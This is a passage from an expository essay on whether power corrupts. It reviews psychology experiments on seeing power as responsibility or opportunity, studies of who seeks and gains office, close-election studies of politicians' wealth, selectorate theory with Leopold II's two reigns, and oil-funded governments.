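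Lamprinakos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Kenneth DeMarree and colleagues with a similar result. The researchers prompted people to cooperate or to compete, asked them to recall having or lacking power, and then had them play games with money. Those who had recalled having power followed the prompt, but it had no effect on the others. Pablo Briñol and Richard Petty, two of the researchers behind the cheating experiments, have also worked on Toader, Moreno and colleagues' project *Power corrupts and being sure of felt power corrupts even more*, which has a gloomier message.

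### Cultures that expect different things of the powerful

People's aims depend partly on what those around them value. People in individualistic cultures tend to think of themselves as independent of others, while those in collectivistic cultures think of themselves more as members of a group. Cai, Guinote and Kou (2023) ran four studies, with 447 people in total, and a meta-analysis to test whether this changes the link between power and corruption. They measured how willing people were to act corruptly, whether they abused their discretion and whether they took bribes. Having power went with more corruption than lacking it among people with an individualistic outlook, but with less among people with a collectivistic one. They found the same difference between people in Britain and people in China.

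Britain and China differ in many ways besides individualism, including how severely they punish bribery, so the comparison between countries is weak evidence on its own. The evidence is stronger because the researchers found the same pattern when they compared individuals' outlooks. But the four studies had 447 people in total, an average of about 112 each, which is few for testing how two influences combine.

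The finding may be compatible with Wei and Jiao's, which was that feeling powerful emboldened people more in countries such as China than in the United States. Culture could strengthen the effect of power on how readily people act and still lead them to act for better ends. For example, a bold official can put his energy into building a hospital instead of collecting bribes.

One reason for the difference may be that people in these cultures associate power with different things. *Construal of power as opportunity or responsibility* (Scholl, Ellemers and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that measured how quickly people connected the word "power" with other words. Western participants associated it more with words about entitlement, such as "deserve", and East Asian participants more with words about responsibility, such as "duty".

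### Responsibility or opportunity

Since 2012, the psychologists Kai Sassenberg, Naomi Ellemers, Daan Scheepers and Annika Scholl have studied these two ways of seeing power. People who see their power as an opportunity think about what it lets them do, while those who see it as a responsibility think about what they must take care of because nobody else can. A teacher who chooses the novels her class will read may be pleased to have the choice, or worry that her pupils will fail their exam if she chooses badly. She may well have both thoughts, though probably not at the same moment.

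The researchers have several ways of getting people to see power as either an opportunity or a responsibility. They asked real managers to write about either the opportunities or the responsibilities of their jobs. In a laboratory game, they told some people that they had the "opportunity and freedom" to divide up tokens, and told others that doing so was their "task and responsibility". They also asked people to imagine being on the organising committee for a sports event and to assess 12 proposals, such as strict security checks. One group judged whether each proposal would make the event a success, and the other judged whether it was ethically responsible. *Construal of Power Overview of Measures and Manipulations* recommends also checking how powerful people feel, because listing their duties might make them feel less powerful, though this did not happen in the researchers' own experiments.

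People who saw their power as an opportunity kept more for themselves. One of the games that Scheepers and colleagues used in 2020 separates a sense of responsibility from the need to please others. One player proposes how to divide some tokens, and the other accepts or refuses. After a refusal, a proposer with little power gets nothing, but a powerful one still gets 90 per cent of what she had assigned to herself, so she has almost no selfish reason to make a fair offer. Powerful proposers in the opportunity group were more selfish than proposers with little power, but those in the responsibility group were not, so something other than fear of a refusal must have restrained them.

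How people think about their power also affects how much advice they take. In *Whether Power Holders Construe Their Power as Responsibility or Opportunity*, De Wit, Scheepers and colleagues (2017) asked leaders in Chile and the Netherlands to estimate things such as the cost of a holiday. The leaders then wrote about an experience of power at work that had involved responsibility or opportunity, or about their last working day, and saw an expert's estimate. Those who had written about responsibility moved further towards the expert's estimate than either of the other groups. In a laboratory version, "team captains" who had read about the responsibilities of their role took more advice because they valued it more, though they were no less confident in their own judgement. In a survey, leaders who felt powerful took less advice, according to their subordinates, if they saw their power as an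 opportunity.

Taking good advice about the price of a holiday is sensible, but it doesn't require concern for other people. These experiments are evidence that feeling responsible makes people consider more before they act, which would help them behave well only if they also considered other people's interests.

The results on selfishness are more directly relevant, but participants can often tell what the researchers expect, a weakness Sturm and Antonakis find throughout research on power. A person who has just read that dividing the tokens is her responsibility may conclude that she is supposed to be fair. The sports committee method has a worse version of this problem, since judging 12 proposals on ethical grounds would make almost anyone think about ethics. Scholl and colleagues acknowledge that some of their methods may work by giving people the goal of helping others, not by changing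 how they see power.

### Why people lose sight of responsibility

In De Wit's experiments, people with power who received no framing behaved like those in the opportunity group. The researchers concluded that most people in Western countries see power as an opportunity unless something reminds them of their responsibilities. If so, many of the reported effects of power may be effects of seeing power as an opportunity.

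People also have a motive to forget their responsibilities, because responsibility is tiring. In experiments published in 2018, Scholl and colleagues measured participants' heart and blood-vessel activity while they gave a speech to a webcam. The pattern of this activity depends on whether people feel able to cope with a task. Participants who had recalled having power as a responsibility showed more signs of strain than those who had recalled it as an opportunity. The responsibility group felt more powerful than people who had recalled having no power, but their bodies responded in much the same way. In four other experiments, people found a powerful position less attractive when they saw it as a responsibility.

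A new manager who lies awake thinking about her team's jobs would sleep better if she saw her post as a reward for her hard work. It is a reasonable guess that people in power drift toward this view, but none of these experiments followed anyone for long enough to test it. If they do, leaders may become less considerate over the years without losing their conscience, because they stop noticing which decisions call for it.

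Powerful people probably feel less responsible for others when they deal with them at a distance. Scholl and colleagues had people imagine managing an assistant in another building. Those who expected to meet the assistant in person felt more responsible than those who expected to work by phone and email. In a survey, feeling more powerful went with feeling more responsible among leaders who identified strongly with their organisation. Among those who identified with it only weakly, feeling more powerful went with feeling less responsible and being more inclined to approve of using power for their own ends. These studies measured feelings and attitudes, and a manager who feels responsible for her staff may still act selfishly towards them.

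### Elected leaders and leaders who must answer

How leaders got their position affects whether they feel responsible. Scholl and colleagues report that, in a 2008 study, David De Cremer and Eric van Dijk told some participants that the experimenter had appointed them as leaders, and others that their followers had elected them. Appointed leaders took more of a shared resource than followers did, but elected leaders did not. When the researchers emphasised responsibility, appointed leaders shared as much as elected ones.

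In Berger and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, winning a competition made overconfident leaders behave worse. An election is also a competition, but its winner owes the position to voters, while someone who wins a test of skill owes it to nobody. Legitimate power, which people accept as rightfully held, may therefore make some leaders feel indebted and others entitled, depending on whom they credit for it.

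Having to answer for decisions can also make people more careful. In a 2013 experiment by Scheepers, Ellemers and Sassenberg, people made business decisions on behalf of a group. When the researchers told them they would be accountable for the results, those whose group had a high standing to lose made safer choices than those whose group had none. Without accountability, the difference disappeared and even tended to reverse. The choices concerned risk, not honesty, but the same mechanism should apply to a mayor who knows that auditors will read her expense claims.

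A mayor who behaves well because of the auditors has dependence-based restraint, which lasts as long as the auditors do. An elected leader may still feel indebted to voters when they can no longer punish her, and that sense of debt would then be internalised. We can't tell from De Cremer and van Dijk's result which kind of restraint the leaders had, since those who believe their followers chose them may also worry more about their followers' opinions.

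### Have other researchers repeated these findings?

The general idea that people respond differently to power has more support than any particular version of it. Several teams, using different traits and temptations, have found that power widens the gap between people with different aims. But most designed new experiments instead of repeating someone else's, and they could choose among many traits. If a team tests communal orientation, moral identity and cultural outlook but reports only the one that worked, the published results will look more consistent than the full results are. Large, preregistered repetitions of the professor's chair experiment and the points game study of moral identity would be more useful than testing another trait.

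Most of the research on framing power as responsibility or opportunity comes from Scholl, Sassenberg, Ellemers, Scheepers and their co-authors, who also wrote the main review. They have replicated several of their own results, in the laboratory and with working managers. After two small studies on power and risk-taking, they ran a third with a larger sample and got the same result. Independent teams have not yet tested the framing the way Many Labs 3 tested the email experiment.

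Detecting moderators requires especially large samples. If power makes one kind of person more selfish and has no effect on another kind, a study needs about four times as many participants to detect that difference as to detect the effect in the first kind alone. Small studies will miss most real moderators. The moderators they do detect will tend to look stronger than they are, so a trait that only weakens the effect of power may appear to reverse it.

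### Character, or the goal of the moment?

The discussion so far has mixed two explanations. The first is that power brings out character, so a kind person with power will usually be kind. The second, which Guinote argues for, is that power brings out whatever goal is active at the time, so even a kind person will be ruthless if the job or situation requires it. Chen's and DeCelles's results fit both, because a person with a strong moral identity probably has moral goals in mind more often than other people. The cheating experiments fit the second explanation better, since the researchers randomly assigned what people thought about.

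The two ideas lead to different advice. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Lamprinakos recommends finding out what people think about behaving ethically before giving them power. That would work well if power brought out character. But his own participants changed how much they cheated after writing down three thoughts. This suggests that an employer would learn little from a careful interview about what a candidate will be thinking as a manager at the end of a bad quarter.

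Bendahan and colleagues found that honesty did not protect leaders, which counts against the idea that power brings out character, but their study was too small to settle the matter. It had about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between honesty and the change in leaders' behaviour, and a lower chance of detecting a weaker one. Honesty also differs from moral identity, since someone may rarely lie and yet not think of himself as especially moral.

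But the result from Bendahan's leaders is harder to dismiss, because they gained actual control over other people's earnings and a larger reward for abusing it, while DeCelles's students only remembered having power. A strong moral identity may be enough to restrain someone who feels powerful for ten minutes with a few lottery points at stake, but not someone who can triple what she gains by being selfish.

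The idea that power brings out the active goal explains the leaders' behaviour more easily, because the obvious goal in a game about money is to earn some. But it doesn't explain everything, because the leaders had just said what a responsible leader should choose, so responsibility must have been on their minds when they began. Either they thought about it less over the 15 decisions, or it mattered less to them than the money.

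An experiment could separate the two ideas by giving communal and exchange-oriented people real control over others' pay and randomly assigning them a role with the stated purpose of either cutting costs or looking after the staff. If power brings out character, communal people should treat their staff better than exchange-oriented people do in both roles, and the gap should grow with power. If power brings out the active goal, the role should affect how people treat their staff more than their character does, and communal people assigned to cut costs should become harsher as they gain power.

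## Does power corrupt people, or do corruptible people seek power?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers decided who got power. Outside the laboratory, people usually have to apply or campaign for it, so those who hold power may have differed from everyone else before they got it.

Suppose that 100 people in a town of 1,000 are already willing to abuse power, and that 30 per cent of them seek it, compared with 10 per cent of the other 900. The seekers are then 30 potential abusers and 90 decent people, so 25 per cent are potential abusers. If all 120 gain power, the share of abusers among them will be two and a half times the share in the town, even though power has changed nobody. If power also corrupts a tenth of the decent seekers, nine more people become abusers, and the share rises to 39 in 120, or 32.5 per cent.

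Most of the difference between these officials and the rest of the town existed before anyone took office, but a researcher who compared the two groups might attribute all of it to power. She would need other comparisons to separate the effect of holding power from the effect of who seeks it. The table is based on the assumption that chance decides which seekers succeed.

| Group | Abusers if power changes nobody | Abusers if power corrupts a tenth of the rest |
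|---|---|---|
| The whole town, before anyone has power | 10% | 10% |
| Seekers who fail | 25% | 25% |
| Seekers who succeed | 25% | 32.5% |
| People who get power by lottery | 10% | 19% |

The researcher can compare unsuccessful power seekers with the town as a whole to measure how much seekers differ in honesty to begin with, and with successful seekers to measure what power does to people who want it. Testing the same people before and after they gain power would also help. Unsuccessful seekers have no power to abuse, so the researcher would need a test of honesty that everyone can take.

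### Who wants power?

Hanna and Wang used such a test in India for *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2017). According to the 2014 draft of the paper, 669 final-year students in Bangalore each rolled a die 42 times in private and reported the results, earning half a rupee per point. An honest student would score 147 on average and reach 173 about once in a hundred attempts, but 34 per cent of the students reported at least 173. Students who cheated were 6.3 per cent more likely to want a government job. Students who gave less to charity in another task were also more likely to want one.

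To check that the dice scores reflected behaviour outside the experiment, the researchers gave the same task to 165 government nurses, with sweets as the prize because the nurses could not be paid in cash. Inspectors had already made surprise visits to the nurses' health centres over two years. Nurses who reported above-average dice scores were 7.1 per cent more likely to be fraudulently absent, collecting pay for a day they hadn't worked.

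Hanna and Wang's explanation is that dishonest people have more to gain than honest people from government jobs in India, because pay depends little on ability and the jobs offer chances to make money corruptly. If that is right, the pattern should change in a country where officials take few bribes and could earn more outside government.

In Denmark, students who want to work in public administration tend to be more honest than their peers. For *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (2019), Barfort, Harmon and colleagues asked law, economics and political science students in Copenhagen to guess the outcomes of dice rolls, but let them see each outcome before entering their guess, so they could cheat. Students who ranked public administration among their top two career choices cheated 10 percentage points less than the others. They also tended to be more generous and to care less about pay,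 and these differences accounted for 30 per cent of the link between honesty and wanting a public career. When the researchers asked the students to choose between public and private jobs at various hypothetical salaries, higher public salaries attracted more of the dishonest students to public jobs.

Selection can therefore make officials more honest than the public. If potential abusers in the imaginary town were half as likely as other people to seek power, instead of three times as likely, only 5 of the 95 seekers would be abusers.

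The Indian result is also much weaker than the imaginary one. If half of all students were cheats, and cheats were 6.3 per cent more likely to want a government job, they would make up 51.5 per cent of those who wanted one. If the 6.3 means percentage points, and half of the honest students wanted such jobs, the share would be 53 per cent. The true link may be stronger, because luck with the dice makes some honest students look like cheats and some cheats look honest.

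A student may want a government job because it is secure, and many government employees have little power over anyone. The Danish study is more relevant because people with degrees in the three subjects fill all of the country's deputy secretary posts and about 40 per cent of the seats in parliament. But neither study tested people who were trying to become ministers, whose opportunities are much greater.

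### Who gets it?

People who want power usually need voters or employers to grant it. If they rejected half of the town's 30 potential abusers and accepted everyone else, 15 of the 105 people in power, or 14 per cent, would be abusers.

Many people suspect the opposite, that ruthless people get ahead. Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020), in *People with disagreeable personalities*, tested this by measuring the personalities of American students and, about 14 years later, how much power they had at work. They define disagreeable people as quarrelsome, callous, selfish and manipulative.

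In the first study, with 457 people, students who were one standard deviation more disagreeable later had only 0.05 standard deviations more power (confidence interval −0.04 to 0.14). The figure for extraversion was 0.25. In a second study, with 214 people, the figures were 0.02 for disagreeableness and 0.24 for extraversion. Disagreeable people did no better in organisations with a combative culture.

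Anderson and colleagues also found that disagreeable people intimidated others more at work, which was associated with having more power, but were less generous and helpful, which was associated with having less. These tendencies seem to have offset each other, leaving disagreeable people with no overall advantage in gaining power.

Only about a third of the former students contacted for the first study took part. Being disagreeable also differs from being willing to abuse power, since a charming embezzler might seem agreeable. Still, the results make it unlikely that disagreeable people have a large advantage in ordinary careers.

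Dacher Keltner, one of the psychologists who proposed approach-inhibition theory, argues that groups give power to people who look after others' interests, and that power then makes those people less considerate. He calls this the power paradox. If he is right, people studied before their promotion would look like unusually safe choices.

The evidence for the first half of the paradox is mostly about sociability. Keltner and colleagues describe a summer camp where outgoing children became leaders, and a student fraternity whose more playful teasers had more power in the eyes of the other members. In another fraternity and a sorority, extraverted students rose higher than others. But extraverts are energetic and assertive, not necessarily kind. Members of these two groups rated one another's prominence and respect as well as influence, so part of what the extraverts gained was status. And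 Anderson's disagreeable students ended up with no less power than others, though they should have had less if groups generally favoured considerate people.

The evidence for the second half of the paradox comes largely from the experiments on empathy and selfishness, which had different participants. To confirm the paradox, researchers would have to follow considerate people as they gained power and find that they became less considerate.

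Groups may also prefer selfish representatives when dealing with outsiders. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* describes a game in which elected representatives decided how much to contribute to a shared goal. Those who won re-election after the first game had contributed less than those who lost. A representative who contributes little can save her own group money if other groups make up the shortfall. This fits Keltner's view that groups empower people who advance their interests, but the people they choose won't necessarily treat anyone else well.

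### Narrow winners and narrow losers

In a very close election, chance more or less decides which seekers succeed, which is the assumption behind the table. A candidate who wins by 10,000 votes may be richer or better connected than her opponent, but a 20-vote win may be due to rain that kept a few people at home.

In *MPs for Sale?* (2009), Eggers and Hainmueller used this kind of natural experiment to study the wealth of British politicians. They found probate records, which give the value of a dead person's estate, for 427 Conservative and Labour candidates who had won or come fairly close to winning a seat in general elections between 1950 and 1970. They plotted each candidate's wealth at death against the margin of victory or defeat, and drew one trend line for winners and another for losers. In this method, called a regression discontinuity design, the gap between the lines at a margin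 of zero is an estimate of the effect of winning on wealth.

Conservative candidates who narrowly won died with about £546,000 in 2007 prices, 83 per cent more than the roughly £298,000 left by those who narrowly lost (confidence interval 8 to 212 per cent). Labour candidates who narrowly won died with about 18 per cent less than those who narrowly lost, but the confidence interval ran from 52 per cent less to 31 per cent more, so Labour MPs may have gained or lost modestly.

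Much of the Conservatives' money probably came from company boards, since winning a seat more than tripled their chance of later becoming a director of a publicly traded company. For example, Nigel Lawson resigned as Chancellor of the Exchequer in October 1989. Four months later, while he was still an MP, Barclays Bank made him a director on £100,000 a year, about four times his parliamentary salary. The bank's market value rose by nearly £90 million on the afternoon of the announcement.

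Eggers and Hainmueller think Labour MPs missed out financially because trade unions, which funded the party and sponsored many of its MPs, expected loyalty in return. Conservative MPs had no such dominant sponsor and could work for whichever firms wanted them. Both parties' MPs held the same office, so if the office itself made people greedy, it should have affected both. The difference makes more sense if MPs took the opportunities their backers allowed. But the two parties may also have attracted different kinds of people, who reacted differently to office.

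*Private Returns to Public Office* (2014), by the economists Raymond Fisman, Florian Schulz and Vikrant Vig, makes a similar comparison in India. Indian candidates have to declare their assets each time they stand, according to the Association for Democratic Reforms, which monitors Indian elections, so researchers can see how much richer each candidate has become between two elections. In an early draft of the paper, winners' assets grew 3 to 6 percentage points a year faster than losers', according to the Leap Blog's *business of indian politics* (2012). If a loser's assets grew by 10 per cent a year and a winner's by 14 per cent, 1 million rupees would become 1.61 million for the loser and 1.93 million for the winner after five years. Bastos, an economist who studies Brazilian mayors, reports that the gains were larger in states that people perceived as more corrupt, which suggests that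 some of the money was illicit.

The comparison covers only politicians who stood again and declared their assets a second time. *Financial disclosure and political selection* (2019), a later paper by the same three economists, found that disclosure requirements increased the share of incumbents leaving politics by 13 percentage points, and that those who remained were more likely to win. If those with the most to hide left, the comparison would miss some of the largest gains. The finding is also direct evidence of selection, since a change in the rules altered who stayed in power. Some honest politicians may have left too, because they didn't want their neighbours to know what they owned.

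### Why getting richer doesn't prove that someone has changed

Politicians may become richer simply because the job pays well. Berg (2020), in *Politicians’ Payments in a Proportional Party System*, found that members of the Swedish parliament gained financially from winning a seat, mostly because of their relatively high official pay while in office.

Even illicit wealth does not show that office changed anyone's character. Bastos mentions a Brazilian mayor convicted of illicit enrichment after he put up a public building on land he owned and leased to the municipality. The candidate he defeated might have been just as willing to do this but lacked the opportunity. In a close election, the winner and loser are alike in character beforehand, and only the winner gains the opportunity to steal. If he does, we can conclude that holding office led to the theft, but not that it made him more dishonest.

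A better test of character would put both candidates in the same situation after the election. *Effect of holding office on the behavior of politicians* (2016) did this in Zambia with politicians who had narrowly won or lost an election. They played games that measured reciprocity, the tendency to return favours. Holding office made the winners more reciprocal. Because winners and losers played the same games, the winners' greater opportunities in office cannot directly explain the difference.

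It is less clear whether holding office had changed them for the worse. An official who feels obliged to return favours may give a contract to the businessman who paid for her campaign, but she may also keep a promise to a colleague or work harder for the people who elected her. Drazen and Ozbay suggest reciprocity as a reason elected leaders might show more regard for others than appointed ones. The Zambian result shows that people can learn a habit in office that both corruption and much of ordinary politics rely on.

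### Before and after promotion

Few studies have followed the same people into positions of power. *Can Becoming a Leader Change Your Personality?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) used two national surveys that had questioned the same people three times, about ten years apart in the United States and four years apart in Australia. The study matched employees who became supervisors with employees who did not but were similar in age, sex, education, pay and original personality.

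New supervisors became more conscientious, meaning more organised and dependable, than people who did not become supervisors. The effect was 0.37 standard deviations among the 90 American supervisors and 0.12 among the 431 Australian ones. Their emotional stability did not increase significantly. In Australia, the increase in conscientiousness seemed to come from the greater demands of the job.

This is some evidence against the idea that promotion generally makes people careless, but conscientiousness is not the same as moral restraint, since a well-organised manager can still bully her staff. The participants also described their own personalities. Li and colleagues included only people who were still supervisors in the third survey, so anyone who had already lost the position for behaving badly would be missing.

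### How much can each process explain?

The political scientist Brian Klaas argues in *Corruptible* (2021) that power attracts corruptible people, that others give it to them for poor reasons such as their confidence, and that it then makes them worse. He also thinks institutions can weaken each step. For example, he contrasts an American police force whose recruitment video showed heavily armed officers with New Zealand's police, whose funny video stressed helping people. The two videos would appeal to different applicants before either force had trained anyone.

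Klaas warns that powerful people can also seem worse than they are, because they sometimes have to choose between options that all hurt someone, they have more chances to do harm, and people watch them more closely.

The evidence supports Klaas's view that institutions are important. Dishonest students were more attracted to government jobs than honest students in India, but less attracted in Denmark, and disclosure rules drove some Indian politicians out. The evidence gives less support to the idea that corruptible people are good at getting power, at least if they are openly selfish or aggressive.

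Selection probably explains a modest part of the difference between officials and other people in most settings, and in countries like Denmark it may make officials better. Selection could matter much more for posts that offer enormous wealth or the chance to hurt people, which these studies did not cover. It cannot explain why randomly chosen leaders took more from their followers when they had more power, or why narrow Conservative winners died richer than narrow losers.

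In both cases, the powerful had more to gain and more ways to gain it. Opportunity may therefore explain most of power's effect on conduct, without any change in character. The evidence is weakest for the claim that holding power for years makes people morally worse. The Zambian politicians became more inclined to return favours and the new supervisors became more dependable, but neither study measured whether its subjects had become more willing to wrong others.

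## What happens when rulers no longer need the people they rule?

Labour MPs may have missed out on money because the trade unions that backed them expected loyalty. Rulers of countries depend on backers too, who can range from a few generals to millions of voters. If power corrupts mainly by removing the need to behave well, rulers who depend on fewer people should treat everyone else worse, whatever their character.

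### Selectorate theory

Selectorate theory turns this idea into a model. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out in full in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They assume that every ruler wants above all to stay in office, and then to control as much of the government's money as possible, so good and bad rulers in the model differ only in whom they have to please.

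*Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) defines the selectorate as everyone who has some chance of becoming one of the ruler's essential supporters, and the winning coalition as the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler must keep to stay in office. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate was 197 barons and the pope. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq, every adult could vote, so the selectorate was large, but Saddam needed only the Republican Guard and his own clan. A winning coalition can be smaller than it looks. In many Indian constituencies, a local patron could deliver a block of votes, so politicians had to satisfy a few patrons instead of many voters.

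Rulers can reward their supporters with private goods, such as cash, government contracts and permission to take bribes, which go only to the people they choose. Or they can provide public goods, such as clean water and honest courts, which benefit everyone. Suppose a country has a million inhabitants and its ruler has 1,000,000 to spend. She can share the money among her supporters or build a water system worth 50 to each inhabitant.

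| | 100 supporters | 100,000 supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Each supporter's share of the money | 10,000 | 10 |
| Value of the water to each supporter | 50 | 50 |
| What the supporters prefer | The money | The water |

The water project is worth 50 million to the country in both cases, but the ruler with 100 supporters will not build it, because a rival could then offer each of her supporters 10,000 to change sides. She would build it only if she had more than 20,000 supporters, because each one's share of the money would then be less than the 50 that the water is worth to them. A ruler with a small coalition is therefore free to behave badly, and she can also lose power for behaving well.

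The ruler with 100 supporters may not have to give them the whole 1,000,000. A supporter who helps a rival into office can't be sure of keeping his place, because the rival may prefer other people. If the rival chose 100 supporters at random from a selectorate of a million, the defector would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being chosen, so a promised share of 10,000 would be worth an average of 1 to him. If the selectorate were a junta of 200 officers, his chance would be one in two and the promise would be worth 5,000. Real conspirators can bargain for better odds, but supporters who are easy to replace still stay loyal for less, so the ruler can keep more for himself.

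According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a ruler who could design her own political system would choose rigged elections in which everyone can vote, because she would need few supporters and have millions of possible replacements for them.

### One king, two countries

Leopold II became king of Belgium in 1865. From 1885 to 1908 he also ruled the Congo Free State, as his personal property rather than a Belgian colony. *Leopold II and the Selectorate* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) treats his two reigns as a natural experiment because the same man ruled both countries at the same time.

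In Belgium, Leopold inherited a constitution that required him to work with an elected parliament. Only 137,000 of nearly six million Belgians could vote when his reign began, but this was fairly democratic for the time. He later supported giving the vote to all men. Workers gained the right to strike. Leopold backed a large road and railway building programme to reduce unemployment, and an 1889 law that banned employing children under twelve and limited older children to twelve hours of work a day.

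When that law passed, Leopold had owned the Congo for four years. He needed only the Force Publique to rule it. Its soldiers earned low wages plus commission on the rubber they delivered. They made villagers collect the rubber, and beat, mutilated or killed those who missed their quotas. The soldiers also received rewards for killing rebels and had to present severed hands as proof, so they cut off the hands of people who had not rebelled, including children. Bueno de Mesquita cites estimates that the regime may have killed as many as ten million people.

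Leopold's character can't explain why he treated the Belgians and the Congolese so differently, since he had the same character in both places. Nor can a gradual change in him, because he kept supporting reforms in Belgium while his agents terrorised the Congo. But the countries differed in more than the size of the winning coalition. The Belgians were his compatriots, while he never set foot in the Congo, and he may have cared less about Africans because he was a racist.

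To answer this objection, Bueno de Mesquita compares Leopold with Mobutu Sese Seko, who was himself Congolese and ruled the Congo for 32 years after taking power in 1965. Mobutu also relied on a small coalition, stole enormous sums and, by the estimate Bueno de Mesquita uses, murdered hundreds of thousands of people. The comparison shows that a ruler can plunder the Congo without racial prejudice against its people. Prejudice may still have played a part in what Leopold did, because two rulers can commit similar crimes for different reasons.

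Bueno de Mesquita concludes that the Congo shows the real Leopold better than Belgium does. If so, two explanations apply at once: Leopold no longer needed to behave well, and this brought out a greed he already had. But Bueno de Mesquita accepts that some rulers with small coalitions do good. Once they have paid their supporters, they can spend what is left as they like. He names Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Deng Xiaoping of China as autocrats who cared about the public. He thinks such people are rare, and that even well-meaning autocrats usually have bad ideas about how to help. Mao Zedong seems to have wanted to improve the lives of the poor, yet his Great Leap Forward caused them terrible hardship. Fiske's theory that people stop paying attention to those they don't depend on may partly explain this, since a ruler who can't lose office over a famine has less need to find out whether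 there is one.

Even in the Congo, Leopold was not completely independent of other people. Outsiders, especially the campaigner Edmund Morel, noticed that the colony exported great riches and imported almost nothing except weapons. The scandal that followed forced Leopold to hand the Congo over to the Belgian state.

### Why dictators get worse

Many dictators govern worse the longer they stay in office, which economic historians have called the "dictator effect". Selectorate theory can explain this pattern without assuming that power slowly corrupts people. An autocrat is more likely than a democratic leader to lose office in the first two years, so he has reason to behave well until he has secured his supporters. If he survives that long, his risk falls below the democrat's and he can do what he always wanted.

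Gilli and Li (2021) propose a different explanation, which depends on what the selectorate knows about the kind of dictator it has. Neither explanation requires or rules out a decay in the dictator's conscience. To tell whether it decayed, historians would need evidence of what he wanted before he was secure in power, and ambitious people have good reason to hide that.

### Does the number of supporters really matter?

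The 2003 book tested selectorate theory on data from many countries and found that those with larger winning coalitions tended to have better health, higher literacy and faster economic growth. But its measure of coalition size was crude, with only five possible values. The measure also had a correlation of 0.8 with standard measures of democracy, so the apparent benefits of a large coalition could have come from something else about democracies.

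Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors tried to rule this out by controlling for democracy, but Clarke and Stone (2008) showed in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* that the control didn't work. Bueno de Mesquita's team first calculated how much of each country's democracy score its coalition size could predict, then controlled only for the remainder. Suppose that people live longer in countries that have both large coalitions and high democracy scores. The data alone can't show which of the two is responsible, but this method attributes the whole difference to coalition size. Clarke and Stone proved that it produces exactly the same estimated effect of coalition size as leaving democracy out.

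They then repeated the analysis with democracy properly included. Of the book's 70 results, 28 were no longer statistically significant and another five were significant in the opposite direction. The original method had exaggerated the effect of coalition size in 64 cases. For example, by the book's estimate, life expectancy was almost 13.5 years higher with the largest coalitions than with the smallest, more than four times the corrected difference.

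In *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues accepted the statistical criticism but not the conclusion. They ran new tests that controlled for the parts of democracy outside the theory, and coalition size had the predicted effect on 28 of 31 public and private goods.

Researchers measuring the effect of coalition size must decide whether to control for free speech and independent courts. According to selectorate theory, rulers allow both because they have large coalitions to please. If that is right, controlling for them removes part of the effect being measured. But if they have other causes, leaving them out can overstate the effect of coalition size. The choice matters a great deal for selectorate theory, but less for whether dependence restrains rulers, since free speech and independent courts also make it harder for rulers to ignore people.

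A different objection is that some narrow elites have governed fairly well. *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory* (Gallagher and Hanson, 2013) argues that, under selectorate theory, communist countries should all resemble North Korea, where a small elite represses everyone else and does little for their welfare. China and Vietnam are also repressive, but they have grown rapidly and greatly reduced poverty. South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore also developed quickly under narrow elites.

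Gallagher and Hanson call the theory "a blunt instrument" for understanding authoritarian rule. They think it wrongly assumes that all supporters want the same things, when a coalition of exporters, for example, may want good ports and educated workers that also benefit other people. They also think it underestimates the threat from people outside the selectorate, who can revolt. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith later added revolution to the model, but the revised version still groups schools and clinics with political freedoms. A ruler in the model therefore can't do what China's rulers did, which was to make people richer without letting them organise. In *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* (2015), Gallagher and Hanson add that it is hard even to say who belongs to the selectorate in a country without meaningful rules for replacing its leader.

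Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, tried to solve the measurement problem with more detailed data from V-Dem, a research project that rates many features of countries' political systems. They compared their new measure with eight standard measures of regime type on 30 aspects of government policy and found that it generally predicted policy better, even among democracies alone or autocracies alone. This is better evidence than the original tests provided, but two of the theory's inventors designed the measure, and accurate prediction does not prove that coalition size causes the policies. A V-Dem policy brief on work by Knutsen and colleagues reports that both the number and the diversity of a regime's supporters affect its survival, which fits Gallagher and Hanson's complaint that size is not enough.

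Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also found that rulers respond to threats before anyone carries them out. In *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (2022), they estimated each ruler's risk of a revolution or coup from conditions such as the economy and the ruler's health. Rulers tended to widen their coalitions when revolution was the greater danger and to shrink them when a coup was. These estimated risks predicted changes in political institutions at least as well as actual revolutions and coups did. People outside the coalition may therefore restrain a ruler for decades without rebelling, and an observer could easily mistake the ruler's restraint for benevolence.

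### Governments that live on oil

Most rulers also need ordinary people's money. A government that depends on taxes needs its people to work and to declare what they earn, and they can reduce what it collects by working less, hiding their income or leaving. A government that sells oil to foreigners needs only a small workforce to produce it. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets much of its income from abroad in this way and most of its people play no part in earning it.

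*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) describes several ways oil could free a government from depending on its people. The government can keep taxes low, so people have less reason to demand a say in how it spends the money. Historians have argued that parliaments in early modern England and France gained influence because kings needed taxes, though the political scientist John Waterbury found little evidence that taxation had led to demands for democracy in the Middle East. An oil-rich government can also buy support with jobs and subsidies, and keep businesses and civic groups too dependent on the state to oppose it. If all this fails, it can afford a larger army and secret police.

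Ross tested the link between oil and authoritarian rule with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Oil exporters were significantly less democratic, even after he accounted for each country's income, its Muslim population, its membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and how democratic it had been five years earlier. He estimated that fuel exports worth 46 per cent of the economy, as in Kuwait, would lower a country's score by about 1.6 points on a ten-point democracy scale. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect.

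But Ross mostly compared countries with one another, and oil producers may have been authoritarian for reasons unrelated to oil. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing each country with itself at other times, a method called fixed effects. Ross reported in a footnote that when he did this, the effect of oil was no longer significant.

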